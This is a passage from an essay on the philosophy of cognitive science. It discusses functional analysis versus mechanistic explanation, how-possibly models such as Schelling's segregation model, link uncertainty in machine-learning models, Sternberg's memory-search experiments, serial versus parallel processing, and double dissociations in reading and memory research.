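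Weiskopf supports the narrower usage with Herbert Simon's distinction between two ways of dividing up a complex system. We can group parts that lie inside or near one another, or parts that interact most strongly. The parts of a family or a financial system belong together because of how they interact. A central bank changes how much people borrow by setting the rate at which it lends to commercial banks, and an economist can explain this without saying where the financial system is located. Weiskopf thinks psychological diagrams work the same way. The length of an arrow in a diagram of working memory doesn't represent anything, whereas the width of the gap in a drawing of two nerve cells matters.

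When Weiskopf repeated this argument in his blog post *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, Piccinini replied in the comments that leaving out spatial relations is one more kind of abstraction, which makes a model sketchier but still mechanistic. Another commenter, Dan Ryder, suspected that the dispute was partly about terminology, since both sides accept a component if researchers can detect it in several independent ways. That seems right, because both sides could agree on every fact about how people sort beetles and still disagree about whether to call SUSTAIN's clusters parts of a mechanism.

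The word "sketch" causes similar trouble, because a model can be incomplete in two ways. JIM doesn't specify how to find axes of symmetry. Psychologists could fill this gap with a step-by-step procedure that doesn't mention nerve cells, which would make JIM a more complete account of the operations involved in recognising objects. JIM would still not explain how nerve cells carry out the procedure. Weiskopf thinks explaining this would answer a new question, while Piccinini and Craver think it would complete the answer to the original one.

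But whether facts about space matter to a psychological explanation is partly an empirical question. One commenter on Weiskopf's post objected that modellers cannot know in advance which facts will be relevant, citing research on how young children learn words. In a 1993 study, an experimenter looked into one of two buckets, each with an unfamiliar object inside, and said "modi". Children later tended to pick the object from that bucket as the modi, apparently because they understood what the experimenter meant to name. In 2011 Larissa Samuelson and colleagues varied the task and found that the experimenter's gaze was neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect. The effect depended instead on whether an object had kept the same location. Samuelson's team explained the results with a model in which objects have positions on maps like those in the brain.

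This is a good reason not to let modellers decide for themselves which facts their models can ignore, but it is weaker evidence that a psychological model has to describe the layout of the brain. The new experiments moved things around in front of the children without changing the layout of their brains, and the commenter conceded that a model with no spatial layout of its own might fit the results equally well.

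### Can behaviour alone confirm an analysis?

The philosopher David Barrett argued in 2014 that psychologists can have good enough evidence for a functional analysis without looking at the brain. If they never could, the mechanists' demand for parts would be justified in practice. Barrett accepts that a functional analysis implies that something in the system carries out each operation, but denies that anyone has to know what it is before accepting the analysis.

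Weiskopf's 2017 paper gives a detailed example of such evidence, from experiments on the store for speech sounds in Baddeley and Hitch's model of working memory. People find it harder to repeat "man, cat, map, cab, can" than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen", because the words in the first list sound more alike. Similarity of meaning has no such effect. In the model, silent speech refreshes the store and turns written words into sounds. Repeating an irrelevant word while reading a list prevents this, and similar-sounding words are then no harder to remember than others. Speech in an unfamiliar language also disrupts memory for written digits, apparently because some sounds enter the store automatically. Each experiment changes one operation in the model and produces the specific effect the model predicts.

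Barrett considers an objection based on Cummins's two multiplying machines, one using repeated addition and the other partial products, which researchers can tell apart by how long they take. The machine that uses partial products could also calculate how long repeated addition would have taken, and wait that long before answering. Its timing would then wrongly suggest that it used repeated addition. Barrett replies that an experimenter might find a task that disables the waiting, and that people are entitled to prefer the simpler analysis anyway.

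The first reply is good because it replaces a general worry about behavioural evidence with a search for one more experiment. Simplicity seems to be a less reliable guide, since one language model appears to add by two routes. So Barrett is right that behaviour can make an analysis worth accepting, but we can only find out how often by looking at individual cases.

### Narrow questions and general models

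A more modest defence limits the questions that a functional analysis has to answer. Rumana credits a 2017 paper by the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro with the example of an experiment by Saul Sternberg, in which people took as long to find a number in a memorised list as to establish that it was missing. Sternberg proposed that people check every item before they respond. Shapiro points out that this explanation describes an operation without mentioning any parts. If Sternberg is right, knowing where in the brain the checking happens would not improve his explanation. But his explanation would not show why each check takes as long as it does, and the parts may matter for that.

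Barberis argues that the trade-off between precision and generality is unavoidable, because a more precise description can only narrow the range of possible systems that a model covers. A modeller who wants to explain what many systems have in common therefore has good reason to leave out their parts.

Barberis takes an example from Weiskopf, lateral inhibition in the eye, in which each light receptor reduces the activity of its neighbours. Suppose each receptor's output is the light it receives minus one fifth of the light its two neighbours receive. A row of receptors looks at a surface that changes from dark to bright:

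| | Dark | Dark edge | Middle | Bright edge | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Output | 6 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 12 |

The receptor at each end of the row has a neighbour outside the table that receives the same light. The output dips just before the surface starts to brighten and peaks just after it stops brightening, although the light itself has no dip or peak. This would explain why people see a dark stripe and a bright stripe there, which vision scientists call Mach bands.

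Lateral inhibition, in which cells inhibit their neighbours, occurs in the eyes of both horseshoe crabs and vertebrates. The crab's compound eye consists of many simple units, while the vertebrate retina has several layers and many more types of cell. A precise model of the crab's eye would miss what the two have in common.

The example shows that generality can be worth a loss of detail, but it doesn't show that the general explanation does without parts. Receptors that inhibit their neighbours are organised parts, so mechanists can accept this explanation just as they accept Levy and Bechtel's gene patterns. Craver himself has written that more abstract diagrams of the hippocampus reveal regularities that more precise ones hide. Generality also isn't enough to make a model explanatory. For example, "it gives the right sum" is true of every correct adder but doesn't explain any of them.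 Barberis's argument works best against the claim that more detail about parts always improves an explanation, but Craver and Kaplan have rejected that claim too.

### Whether tasks exist apart from whoever performs them

Rumana thinks most of these defences concede too much, because they try to distinguish functional analysis from mechanistic explanation by what functional analysis leaves out. Rumana proposes instead that functional analysis includes something extra, the task.

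In the sum 36 + 59, the ink marks on the page form digits, the digits stand for numbers, the numbers have a sum, and the sum makes "95" the correct answer. None of these relations is a cause or a part of the person adding. But a person who gets the answer right has to go through steps that correspond to them, such as recognising the digits, working out which numbers they stand for, finding the sum and writing it down. Rumana argues that a functional analysis explains correct answers by showing how the person's steps line up with the structure of the task. Even a complete description of the person's parts would leave out that structure.

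Philosophers who deny that tasks are independent do better to define a machine's task by what its designers built it to do, and a brain's by what evolution selected it to do. If an adder's task were whatever the adder does, one with a broken wheel that gives 85 would be performing its task perfectly. But if design or selection defines the task, a full description of the mechanism and its history already includes it, and functional analysis would no longer count as a separate kind of explanation.

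This disagreement depends on whether abstract things such as numbers and standards of correctness exist in their own right, so it is about more than words, but brain scans and reaction times will not resolve it.

Rumana's account also has a gap. It needs to relate steps in the person to steps in the task, and Rumana admits that psychologists usually cover this relation with filler terms such as "encoding" and "representing". Rumana suggests that a part of the system stands in this relation to the task if it meets a requirement that the task places on the whole system. For example, an adder must somehow keep track of the ten in 15, and the wheel that carries it meets that requirement. But an estimate that already includes the ten meets it equally well. So even if tasks are independent of the mechanisms that perform them, the structure of the sum does not show whether someone is using column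 addition or the two-route method.

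## What a merely possible mechanism can explain

Column addition and the two-route method can both get from 36 and 59 to 95, but knowing this does not show how a particular person did the sum. The mechanists make this point more generally in their case against functional analysis, which includes the premise that how-possibly models do not explain. Craver gives the example of a programmer who simulates parts of human vision in LISP without supposing that the brain carries out LISP's basic operations. Such a program can help researchers work out which mechanisms are possible, but Craver denies that it adequately explains how people see. However, the phrase "how possibly" comes from a philosopher who thought that showing how something was possible could be a complete explanation.

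### Dray's question and Hempel's reply

William Dray made this case in a 1957 book on explanation in history. In one of his examples, a radio listener hears that a baseball fielder has caught a ball high up against a 20-foot fence, and cannot see how anyone could have reached it. The listener then learns that the fielder had climbed a ladder to a platform. This explains how the catch was possible, but it doesn't show that the catch had to happen, since the fielder could still have dropped the ball.

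On Carl Hempel's account, the leading one at the time, explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and earlier conditions, which shows that it had to happen. Dray thought the listener only wanted to know why the catch was not impossible. Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, quotes Dray's view that the two sorts of explanation are "answers to different kinds of questions". But as Verreault-Julien explains in *Understanding With Models*, Dray required the answer to name a real condition without which the event could not have happened, so a ladder that the fielder might have climbed, but didn't, would not be enough.

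Hempel replied that people need to hear different facts because they start with different beliefs, and that this does not create a second kind of explanation. On this view, the ladder is part of the ordinary explanation of the catch, along with the flight of the ball and the fielder's skill, and the listener needed to hear only the part they were missing. Hempel did distinguish true explanations from potential ones, which have the right logical form but may contain false statements.

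Verreault-Julien points out that later philosophers, including Craver, use Dray's phrase "how-possibly" for something closer to Hempel's potential explanations. This makes the premise seem less significant. If a how-possibly model is an unconfirmed conjecture, nobody can yet rely on it to explain how people actually see or add, though it may still answer a different question.

### Schelling's coins

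The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, from the 1970s, is a good test of what a merely possible mechanism can explain. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* describes a version with two types of coin on a board with some empty squares. A coin stays where it is if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own type. Otherwise the player moves it to the nearest empty square, and keeps moving coins until all of them can stay.

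Suppose a copper coin has eight neighbours, three copper and five silver. Its neighbours are 37.5 per cent copper, above the 30 per cent it needs, so it stays. If one copper neighbour leaves and its square remains empty, the coin has two copper neighbours out of seven, or about 29 per cent, and must move too. Its departure may push other copper coins below 30 per cent, and its arrival elsewhere may do the same to silver coins there. The board ends up divided into copper areas and silver areas, although the rule allows every coin to stay where most of its neighbours are of the other type.

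Verreault-Julien argues that Schelling's model undermined the belief that only strong prejudice could segregate a city. People already knew that cities can be segregated, but the model shows that milder preferences could be enough to cause it. It does not identify a necessary condition, which Dray required, because discriminatory laws could segregate a city whose residents had no such preferences.

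Schelling's model also adds a candidate cause, but having more candidates is not always progress. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, observes that if "possible" means "not ruled out by what we know", the less people know, the more possible explanations they have. In early 2021, doctors did not know why some people developed unusual blood clots after AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. One specialist suspected the virus that carried the vaccine into cells, an additive or the production process. Someone without medical training could have ruled out fewer causes and would have had a longer but no better list. Later research pointed to the carrier virus.

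A possible mechanism can also help someone see how something could happen. *How to Explain How-Possibly* (Brainard, 2020) distinguishes this from merely knowing that it could. Someone who hears that a simulation ended with a divided board knows that mild preferences can divide a city, and following the copper coin lets them imagine how. Functional analysis often helps in the same way, for example by describing how to find a word by repeatedly halving a dictionary.

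Weiskopf exempts from the premise the question of how physically different systems can share an ability. Answering that question takes a whole range of possible mechanisms. For addition, the range might include wheels that carry, an electronic adder and a person who estimates. Very different parts can allow for the ten in 15, so it is not surprising that a child and a chip can both add. But their actual mechanisms better explain why this child and this chip both get 95. Weiskopf's exception is sound but narrow, because it covers only questions about what is possible.

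### Evidence that something is possible

Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, treats the two sorts of explanation as different claims, for which models provide evidence. They have these forms:

```
how-actually:   p because q
how-possibly:   ◇(p because q)
```

The symbol ◇ means "it is possible that". In Schelling's case, *p* is that a city becomes segregated and *q* is that its residents would rather not be in a small minority. The claim that *q* could explain *p* can be true even when the claim that *q* does explain *p* is false. For example, researchers might have good evidence that discriminatory laws segregated a particular city and still be right that mild preferences could have done so.

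A claim that a mechanism is possible needs its own evidence, and how much depends on the kind of possibility. The laws of nature allow a solid ball of gold a kilometre wide, even if none exists, but not one of uranium, which would set off a chain reaction before it got that big. Verreault-Julien argues that *q* is a possible explanation of *p* only if both are possible in the relevant sense. Kipling's story that the camel got its hump by saying "Humph!" has the form of an explanation, but nothing known about animals allows a noise to have that effect.

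In 2010, the philosopher Patrick Forber distinguished two kinds of how-possibly explanation in evolutionary biology. A "global" explanation shows that some process could produce a result in an idealised population. Forber thinks it needs no observations, only consistency with a stated set of information. A "local" explanation shows that a known process could have produced an observed result in a real population, given what biologists know about that population. Only the starting conditions in a local explanation may be speculative.

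The same distinction is useful for models of the mind. JIM, a network that recognises mugs by their parts, shows that a system of simple units could do this if the right units fired together. It does not yet show that human nerve cells could, because its links carry signals at infinite speed. JIM still has some value as evidence. In reply to a similar objection, Verreault-Julien argues that the claim of possibility is about the world, so not every assumption in the model has to be literally possible. For JIM, the claim would be that people could recognise mugs because cells that respond to the same part fire in step. A slower way of keeping cells in step might be enough, but someone has to show that brains could have one.

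### Models that would take too long

A model can give the right answer to every question and still not describe a possible mechanism, because its steps would take too long. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that models of thinking must be tractable, meaning that a system with realistic time and memory could complete the computations they describe.

One proposal is that people decide what to believe by finding the most coherent set of beliefs. Some pairs of beliefs support each other, so it is better to accept both or reject both, while other pairs conflict, so it is better to accept exactly one. The most coherent choice satisfies as many of these constraints as possible. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because each extra belief doubles the number of combinations. With 60 beliefs there are 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion, and a machine checking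 a billion per second would take more than 36 years. Other methods are much faster in many cases, but the problem belongs to a large family for which nobody has found a method that stays fast for every large case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proposal therefore fails even as a how-possibly model of everything a person believes, unless someone can show that people face only the easier cases. For example, if there are only five conflicts, they involve at most ten beliefs. A system could try all 1,024 ways of accepting or rejecting those ten, and for each one use a known fast method to settle the rest. Van Rooij recommends looking for restrictions like this, and researchers can then check whether people's beliefs contain so few conflicts. Saying that people only approximate the best answer is not enough, because a good approximation can also be too hard to compute.

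Feldman and Ballard's limit of about 100 steps in a row for recognising an object is a test of the same kind. Such tests can reject a model before anyone has found the parts that would carry it out. Researchers also learn from them what cannot be the explanation, which Verreault-Julien considers as valuable as learning what could be.

### Working programs as existence proofs

A working program has passed some of these tests, because at least one mechanism produces the behaviour and finishes in a reasonable time on the computer that runs it. Researchers call such a program an existence proof.

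A trained network that recognises objects shows more than a purely mathematical proof of possibility does. Mathematicians have shown that a neural network with one layer of units between its input and output can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as anyone likes, if it has enough units. Verreault-Julien applies this result to vision. If the brain's responses to images follow some function, a network could approximate it. But the theorem doesn't show that training would find the right weights, or that the brain computes the function in the same way. The network might also need far too many units to build. A trained network shows that building and training one is practical, but it doesn't show that the brain works in the same way.

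An existence proof can still matter for theories of the human mind, because it refutes arguments that assume there is no alternative. For example, language models produce grammatical sentences although no programmer wrote rules of grammar into them. This refutes the argument that people must have such rules built into their brains because nothing could produce grammatical sentences without built-in rules. People may still have built-in rules. Language models train on trillions of words, thousands of times more than a child hears, so their success does not show that a child could learn grammar in the same way from a child's experience.

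When Newell and colleagues used the Logic Theorist to explain human thinking, their argument also relied on the lack of a serious rival explanation. Trained networks now prove theorems too, so a program's success at proving them is much weaker evidence that people use the same processes as the program.

On Pearson's account, a model that serves as an existence proof can show that a general strategy is suitable for explaining something, even if the model is wrong about the details. Similarly, investors can choose a sensible strategy for their aims and still lose money on the particular shares they buy. Pearson's example is the nineteenth-century biologist Wilhelm His, who built simple physical models of how animals develop. On this view, a network that learns to recognise objects supports the strategy of explaining recognition by learning in many simple units, but it gives little support to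 the claim that the brain contains the particular circuits that training produced in that network.

### Sullivan on opaque networks

Scientists also use trained networks to study things other than minds, often without knowing how the networks reach their answers. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world with these networks is "link uncertainty" rather than this opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to explain.

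The argument starts with Schelling's model, which shows the same thing about cities whether someone runs it with coins or on a computer. In the 1970s, the model lacked evidence that people's preferences help to segregate real neighbourhoods. Research in the 1990s provided some, and in Sullivan's view, only then could the model help to explain actual segregation.

Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

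| What the network does | What links its answers to the causes |
|---|---|
| Distinguishes skin cancer from harmless moles in photographs | Extensive medical knowledge about how cancerous moles look |
| Predicts illnesses from patients' medical records | Partial knowledge; some predictions may depend on which tests doctors chose to order |
| Guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Very little; the network used grooming and photo conventions as well as facial features |

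Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, the last network told them apart 91 per cent of the time. Its creators took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network may have relied on how the men posed for a dating site, which hormones before birth do not determine, so its accuracy is poor evidence for the theory. Sullivan concludes that the three networks differ in how much they help us understand because their links differ.

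The comparison shows that links matter, but all three networks are opaque, so it cannot show whether opacity matters too. Sullivan argues that some opacity is plainly harmless. A climate scientist can use a program that computes factorials, such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, without knowing the order in which it multiplies. Critics reply that the scientist knows exactly which function the program computes, whereas nobody can give a comparably short description of what a large trained network computes.

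They also doubt that opacity and link uncertainty are separate problems. In a well-known case, a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photos. Discovering this taught researchers something about the network and also showed them that its answers had little to do with wolves. Their doubt seems right, although researchers can sometimes check the link without looking inside the network. Verreault-Julien describes a network that predicted how quickly people would spot objects of 16,777,216 different colours against a natural background, including objects as they would look to animals that cannot tell red from green. The researchers tested 25 of the colours on people, and the results fitted the predictions. The network's results suggest how tigers could have evolved orange fur, which is good camouflage against prey that cannot tell orange from green. The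 test makes this explanation more credible as a possibility, but it doesn't show that tigers are orange for that reason.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that Sullivan exaggerates how much such networks explain. Jensen argues that they have a firm basis in data but leave open which causal mechanisms produce the patterns they find, so they are more like phenomenal models such as Balmer's formula than like Schelling's model. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, acknowledges that machine-learning models differ from Schelling's in being driven by data rather than by a theory or hypothesis. Schelling's rule about neighbours is itself a proposed cause of segregation. The network that predicts schizophrenia from medical records contains no comparable proposal about what causes the illness. It shows that the illness can be predicted from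 records, but does not provide a how-possibly explanation of it.

Sullivan's argument is about people who use a network to understand something else. If the aim is to explain how a language model adds, the network itself is what needs explaining, and Sullivan agrees that not knowing how a model carries out its steps can then prevent understanding. A second program that adds equally well would show only another way the language model might add.

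## Choosing between rival diagrams from reaction times and brain damage

Two diagrams of an ability can predict the same answers but different reaction times, or different mistakes after brain damage. Psychologists used these differences to choose between diagrams long before they had brain scans guided by models such as SUSTAIN.

### Searching a memorised list

The best-known attempt is Saul Sternberg's work on memory search, which Shapiro used as an example of an explanation that names no parts. Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed students a list of one to six different digits, one at a time. About two seconds later a test digit appeared. The students pulled one lever if it had been in the list and another if not. The eight students whose results Sternberg reported pulled the wrong lever in only 1.3 per cent of trials, so the evidence came from how long they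 took to respond.

Each extra digit in the list added about 38 milliseconds, and a straight line fitted the averages almost perfectly:

```
response time = 397 + 38 × (number of digits in the list)   milliseconds
```

This gives about 435 milliseconds for one digit and 625 for six. Sternberg took the 38 milliseconds as the time to compare the test digit with one digit in memory, and the other 397 as the time for everything that did not depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the test digit and pulling the lever. We would expect a straight line if people make the comparisons one at a time and each takes equally long on average.

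Sternberg then asked whether people stop searching when they find the digit. If they do, a list of six digits requires six comparisons when the test digit is absent, but only 3.5 on average when it is present. For a list of *s* digits, the averages are *s* and (*s* + 1)/2, so each extra digit should slow "yes" responses only half as much as "no" responses. For lists of two to six digits, the two slowdowns differed by only about 3 milliseconds per digit, which could easily be due to chance. Sternberg concluded that people go through the whole list even after they have found the digit. This could save time if checking whether there has been a match is slow and interrupts the search, because people would then need to check only once, at the end.

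In a second experiment, the students kept the same list for 60 practice trials and 120 test trials. The slope was again 38 milliseconds, so familiarity with a list did not speed up the search. The students said they silently rehearsed the digits, but the search was about four times as fast as silent speech. Sternberg therefore thought rehearsal was a separate process that kept the list in memory. The students' reports alone might have led to the wrong diagram.

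### How a parallel search can take just as long

Sternberg's diagram has an obvious rival, in which people compare the test digit with every digit in the list at once:

```
Serial:    test digit --> [ compare with each digit in turn ] --> [ any match? ] --> lever

Parallel:  test digit --> [ compare with all digits at once ] --> [ any match? ] --> lever
```

A parallel search can also take longer for longer lists. If some comparisons take longer than others and the response has to wait for the slowest, more comparisons mean a longer wait on average. Sternberg calculated how much a longer list could slow such a search if the comparisons did not affect one another, and found that the students had slowed down more than that.

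But Townsend (1990) points out in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that this calculation excludes only parallel searches with unlimited capacity, in which each comparison runs as fast alongside others as it would alone. The comparisons might instead share a limited capacity. Suppose an internet connection can download one file in 40 seconds. Four files take 160 seconds if they download one after another. They also take 160 seconds if they all download at once, because each downloads at a quarter of the speed. Someone who knows only when the last file arrived cannot tell whether the files downloaded one at a time or all at once.

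Mental comparisons presumably vary in length, but a parallel search can still imitate a serial one. Suppose the search can finish one comparison every 40 milliseconds on average, and a comparison is always equally likely to finish in the next moment, however long it has been running. With four digits, each comparison gets a quarter of the capacity and would take 160 milliseconds on average. The first of the four therefore finishes after an average of 160/4 = 40 milliseconds. The remaining three then share the capacity. Each would need another 120 milliseconds on average, so the first of them finishes after 120/3 = 40. The last two comparisons also add 40 milliseconds each, for a total of 160.

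The average search times, in milliseconds, for lists of different lengths are:

| Digits in the list | Serial | Parallel, unlimited capacity | Parallel, shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 4 | 160 | 83 | 160 |
| 6 | 240 | 98 | 240 |

In a parallel search with unlimited capacity, each extra digit adds less time than the one before. If the comparisons share a limited capacity, the times match those of a serial search whose comparisons vary in the same way, in both average and spread. The slopes for present and absent digits are also equal, because the response waits for every comparison in both cases. Sternberg's straight line is therefore good evidence that capacity is limited, but not that the search is serial. A flat line can be strong evidence of a parallel search, because a serial search should take longer with more digits.

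Townsend and others had shown this by the early 1970s, but Townsend complained in 1990 that many researchers still treated a rising line as a sign of serial processing. Some argued that the serial explanation was simpler. Townsend replied that simplicity is hard to measure and that the parallel explanation may be the simpler one. For example, in some search tasks the line becomes nearly flat with practice, and it seems simpler to suppose that a parallel search gained capacity than that a serial search became parallel. This is also a problem for Barrett's appeal to simplicity.

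### Measurements that separate the two

Other experiments can better distinguish serial from parallel search. In one design, every item on a screen is a target, and people may respond as soon as they find one. A serial search always succeeds with the first item, so the number of targets should not affect response time. In most parallel searches, more targets should make the response faster, because the quickest of several comparisons tends to finish sooner than a single one. These experiments have mostly supported parallel processing. However, this design would not detect the shared-capacity search in the table, because its first comparison to finish takes 40 milliseconds on average however many are running.

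Stopping a search early can sometimes show whether it processes items one at a time or shares its capacity among several at once. If an internet connection fails halfway through a download of four files, fetching them one at a time leaves two complete files, whereas fetching them all at once leaves four half-finished ones. If a display of letters disappears too soon, a serial process should leave at most one letter partly identified, while a parallel process may leave several. With a parallel process, people should therefore often confuse letters with similar ones, such as E with F, and their second guesses should reveal what they had partly identified. The test only works if items can be partly processed, and it cannot distinguish a parallel process from one that switches rapidly between items.

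Another method is to slow two operations separately and then together. Sternberg introduced a version of it in 1969. He assumed that the operations were serial and used the timings to find out whether two changes affected the same operation. Townsend and others later extended the method to test whether the operations are serial. Suppose two operations each take 200 milliseconds, and an experimenter can slow either of them by 50. If they happen in sequence, the total rises from 400 to 450 when one is slowed and to 500 when both are. If they happen in parallel and the response waits for both, the total rises from 200 to 250 whether one or both are slowed. The method depends on finding changes that affect only one operation each, which may be difficult if nobody yet knows what the operations are.

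Townsend recommends combining several tests, because each rests on its own assumptions, and warns that their results may hold only for a particular task. In experiments on matching patterns, for instance, people seemed to process simple patterns in parallel but complex ones serially. Memory search is still disputed. Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory* reports that Sternberg, after reviewing the evidence in 2016, still considered a serial search of the whole list the best explanation. Other experiments have found strong evidence of serial search in some people and parallel search in others. If so, there may be no single correct diagram of how people search their memory.

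### What brain damage can show

A brain injury may disrupt one operation and leave others working, so neuropsychologists compare what different patients can and cannot do. In a double dissociation, one patient does well on task A but badly on task B, and another does the reverse. The usual explanation is that each task needs at least one box that the other doesn't, and that each patient has damage to a different one of these boxes.

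*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives an early example from research on memory. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, a patient called HM could still repeat six digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. Another patient, KF, had the opposite problem after a head injury, and could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally.

HM's condition fits a diagram in which everything passes through the short-term store before reaching the long-term store, since damage to the later stage need not affect the earlier one. KF's condition doesn't fit this diagram, because damage to the short-term store should also have prevented new long-term memories. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice recalled saying, when he first heard about KF, that such a case was "theoretically impossible". The case is evidence that spoken material can reach the long-term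 store without passing through the short-term store. The dashed line in Atkinson and Shiffrin's diagram stood for one possible route for bypassing the short-term store.

A single patient is often less informative, because one task may just be harder than the other. Someone who can read common words but not rare ones probably doesn't have a separate box for each. Even two patients with opposite patterns can mislead. Suppose one system performs both tasks, with these scores after damage:

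| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| Severe damage | 20% | 40% |

One patient may do better on task A than on task B, and a second patient better on B than on A, while the second does worse than the first on both tasks. Both patients could then have damage to a single shared resource, with the second having more. To exclude this explanation, each patient has to outperform the other on one of the tasks, because more damage to a single shared resource should never improve performance.

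For the argument to work, neuropsychologists must also assume that brain damage can remove boxes or arrows from a diagram but cannot add new ones, and that all healthy people share the same diagram. If people's diagrams differed before their injuries, as they may for memory search, two patients' scores might reflect different diagrams.

### Two routes for reading aloud

The longest dispute over this kind of evidence concerns how people read aloud. In the dual-route model, readers can look up the pronunciation of a whole word or work it out from rules about letters and sounds:

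```
          +--> [ look up the whole word ] -----------+
print ----+                                          +--> speech
          +--> [ turn letters into sounds by rule ] -+
```

Either route works for a regular word such as "mint". Looking up the stored pronunciation is needed for "pint", which the rules would make rhyme with "mint", and the rules are needed for an invented word such as "slint", which has no stored pronunciation.

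The dual-route model fits two reading disorders that can follow brain damage. In surface dyslexia, people have trouble with irregular words and often pronounce them as if they were regular. In phonological dyslexia, they can read familiar words but not invented ones. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites an extreme case of each. Patient KT read every regular and invented word correctly but only 47 per cent of irregular words, whereas patient WB read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. On this model, KT had lost much of the upper route and WB the lower one.

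In 1988 the psychologist Mark Seidenberg objected that such diagrams were too vague to show whether their boxes could perform the tasks assigned to them. The diagrams did not specify how the boxes represented words or what steps the boxes followed, so nobody could run them as programs. Seidenberg also questioned the assumption that no single process could pronounce both irregular words such as "pint" and invented words such as "slint". With James McClelland, he trained a neural network on 2,897 one-syllable words. The network had no separate route for irregular words, but it pronounced more than 97 per cent of the training words correctly. It was worse than people at reading invented words. In 1996 David Plaut and colleagues trained an improved network that read all of its 2,998 training words correctly and read invented words about as well as people did.

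The networks show that a single route can read both kinds of word, but people may still use two. Patients like WB are hard to explain with a single route. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater points out that even a dissociation in one direction is strong evidence if a whole class of models cannot reproduce it.

Plaut and colleagues explain the disorders with two routes, one straight from spelling to sound and one through meaning. Unlike the rule route in the older diagram, the direct route can learn irregular words. But if the route through meaning helps with these words during learning, the direct route may not learn them fully. Damage to the route through meaning then causes errors on the words the direct route hasn't learned well. Phonological dyslexia could result from damage to the direct route, or to the representation of sounds that both routes share.

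Max Coltheart, a leading defender of the dual-route model, answered Seidenberg's complaint about vagueness by building a version that runs on a computer. Adjusting its settings reproduces the scores of patients with either disorder. Coltheart also pointed out that some people who have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings still read irregular words normally. Plaut and colleagues reply that these people relied less on meaning to read before their illness or injury. Coltheart calls this explanation circular, and there is often no independent evidence of how a patient read beforehand.

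Plaut and colleagues can, however, explain why people who lose word meanings so often also develop surface dyslexia. In Coltheart's model, the two problems occur together only because the same brain damage tends to cause both. So patients' scores have not settled which diagram is right, but they have narrowed the dispute. Both sides now accept two routes and disagree mainly about what each does.

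### A double dissociation without matching boxes

Another simulation shows that naming boxes after the tasks that patients fail can be misleading. Plaut and Shallice (1993) trained a network to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. Half were concrete, such as "rope", and half abstract, such as "role". The network represented meanings by features such as "made of metal" or "involves change". Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words 4.7, on the theory that people can say more about a rope than about a role.

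One set of connections led from the spelling, through some intermediate units, to a rough version of the meaning. Another set formed a loop between the meaning units and "clean-up" units, which corrected the rough version. Plaut and Shallice removed connections at random from one place at a time, and repeated each kind of damage 50 times. The results resembled two patients with opposite difficulties:

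| | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Patient PW | 67% | 13% |
| Network without 20% of the connections from the spelling | 53% | 25% |
| Patient CAV | 36% | 55% |
| Network without 70% of the connections to the clean-up units | 28% | 43% |

The network used all of its connections for both concrete and abstract words, so the usual inference from PW and CAV, that the two kinds of word depend on different boxes, would be wrong for this network. Concrete words had more features for the clean-up units to work with, so the network could often correct a poor first estimate of a concrete word, but cutting off those units impaired concrete words more. Abstract words depended more on the first estimate. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, concluded that a network's parts may specialise in ways that are not obvious from how it is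 built.

Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is only about the word "module". The two sites of damage contribute differently to reading the two kinds of word, so one could call them modules. That seems fair, and a diagram of this network would be right to have two boxes. But it would be wrong to give them the usual labels, "concrete words" and "abstract words". Better labels would be "make a first guess" and "correct it".

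Damage to a single place can also produce both patterns. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, used a simpler network in which spelling units connect directly to meaning units. They made 100 copies as simulated patients and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections from the spelling units. Most copies then did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some showed the reverse. When they damaged the connections among the meaning units instead, only performance on concrete words was disproportionately impaired. They counted any difference between a copy's scores on the two kinds of word, whereas neuropsychologists often require the difference to be statistically significant.

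Bullinaria also warns that a single unit in a small network can have such a large effect that removing it damages some words and spares others almost arbitrarily. Bullinaria and Chater found that these double dissociations disappeared in larger networks, leaving only the tendency to lose irregular items before regular ones. Avoiding the problem may take tens or even hundreds of times as many intermediate units as the task requires.

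An effect of frequency can also be mistaken for an effect of regularity. In a 1993 simulation by Virginia Marchman, damage to the network impaired regular verbs more than irregular ones. But the training had presented some irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones, and Bullinaria reproduced the effect by varying frequency.

### How much a double dissociation should count

Some critics have taken these simulations to refute cognitive neuropsychology, the study of normal mental processes through patients' impairments. Davies replies that the field never needed a rule that a double dissociation proves separate boxes. Its researchers look for the best explanation of all the evidence, as other scientists do, and the networks gave them more explanations to compare.

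Davies uses Bayes' theorem to show how a double dissociation can support one explanation over another:

```
new odds of two routes = old odds × P(pattern if two routes) / P(pattern if one route)
```

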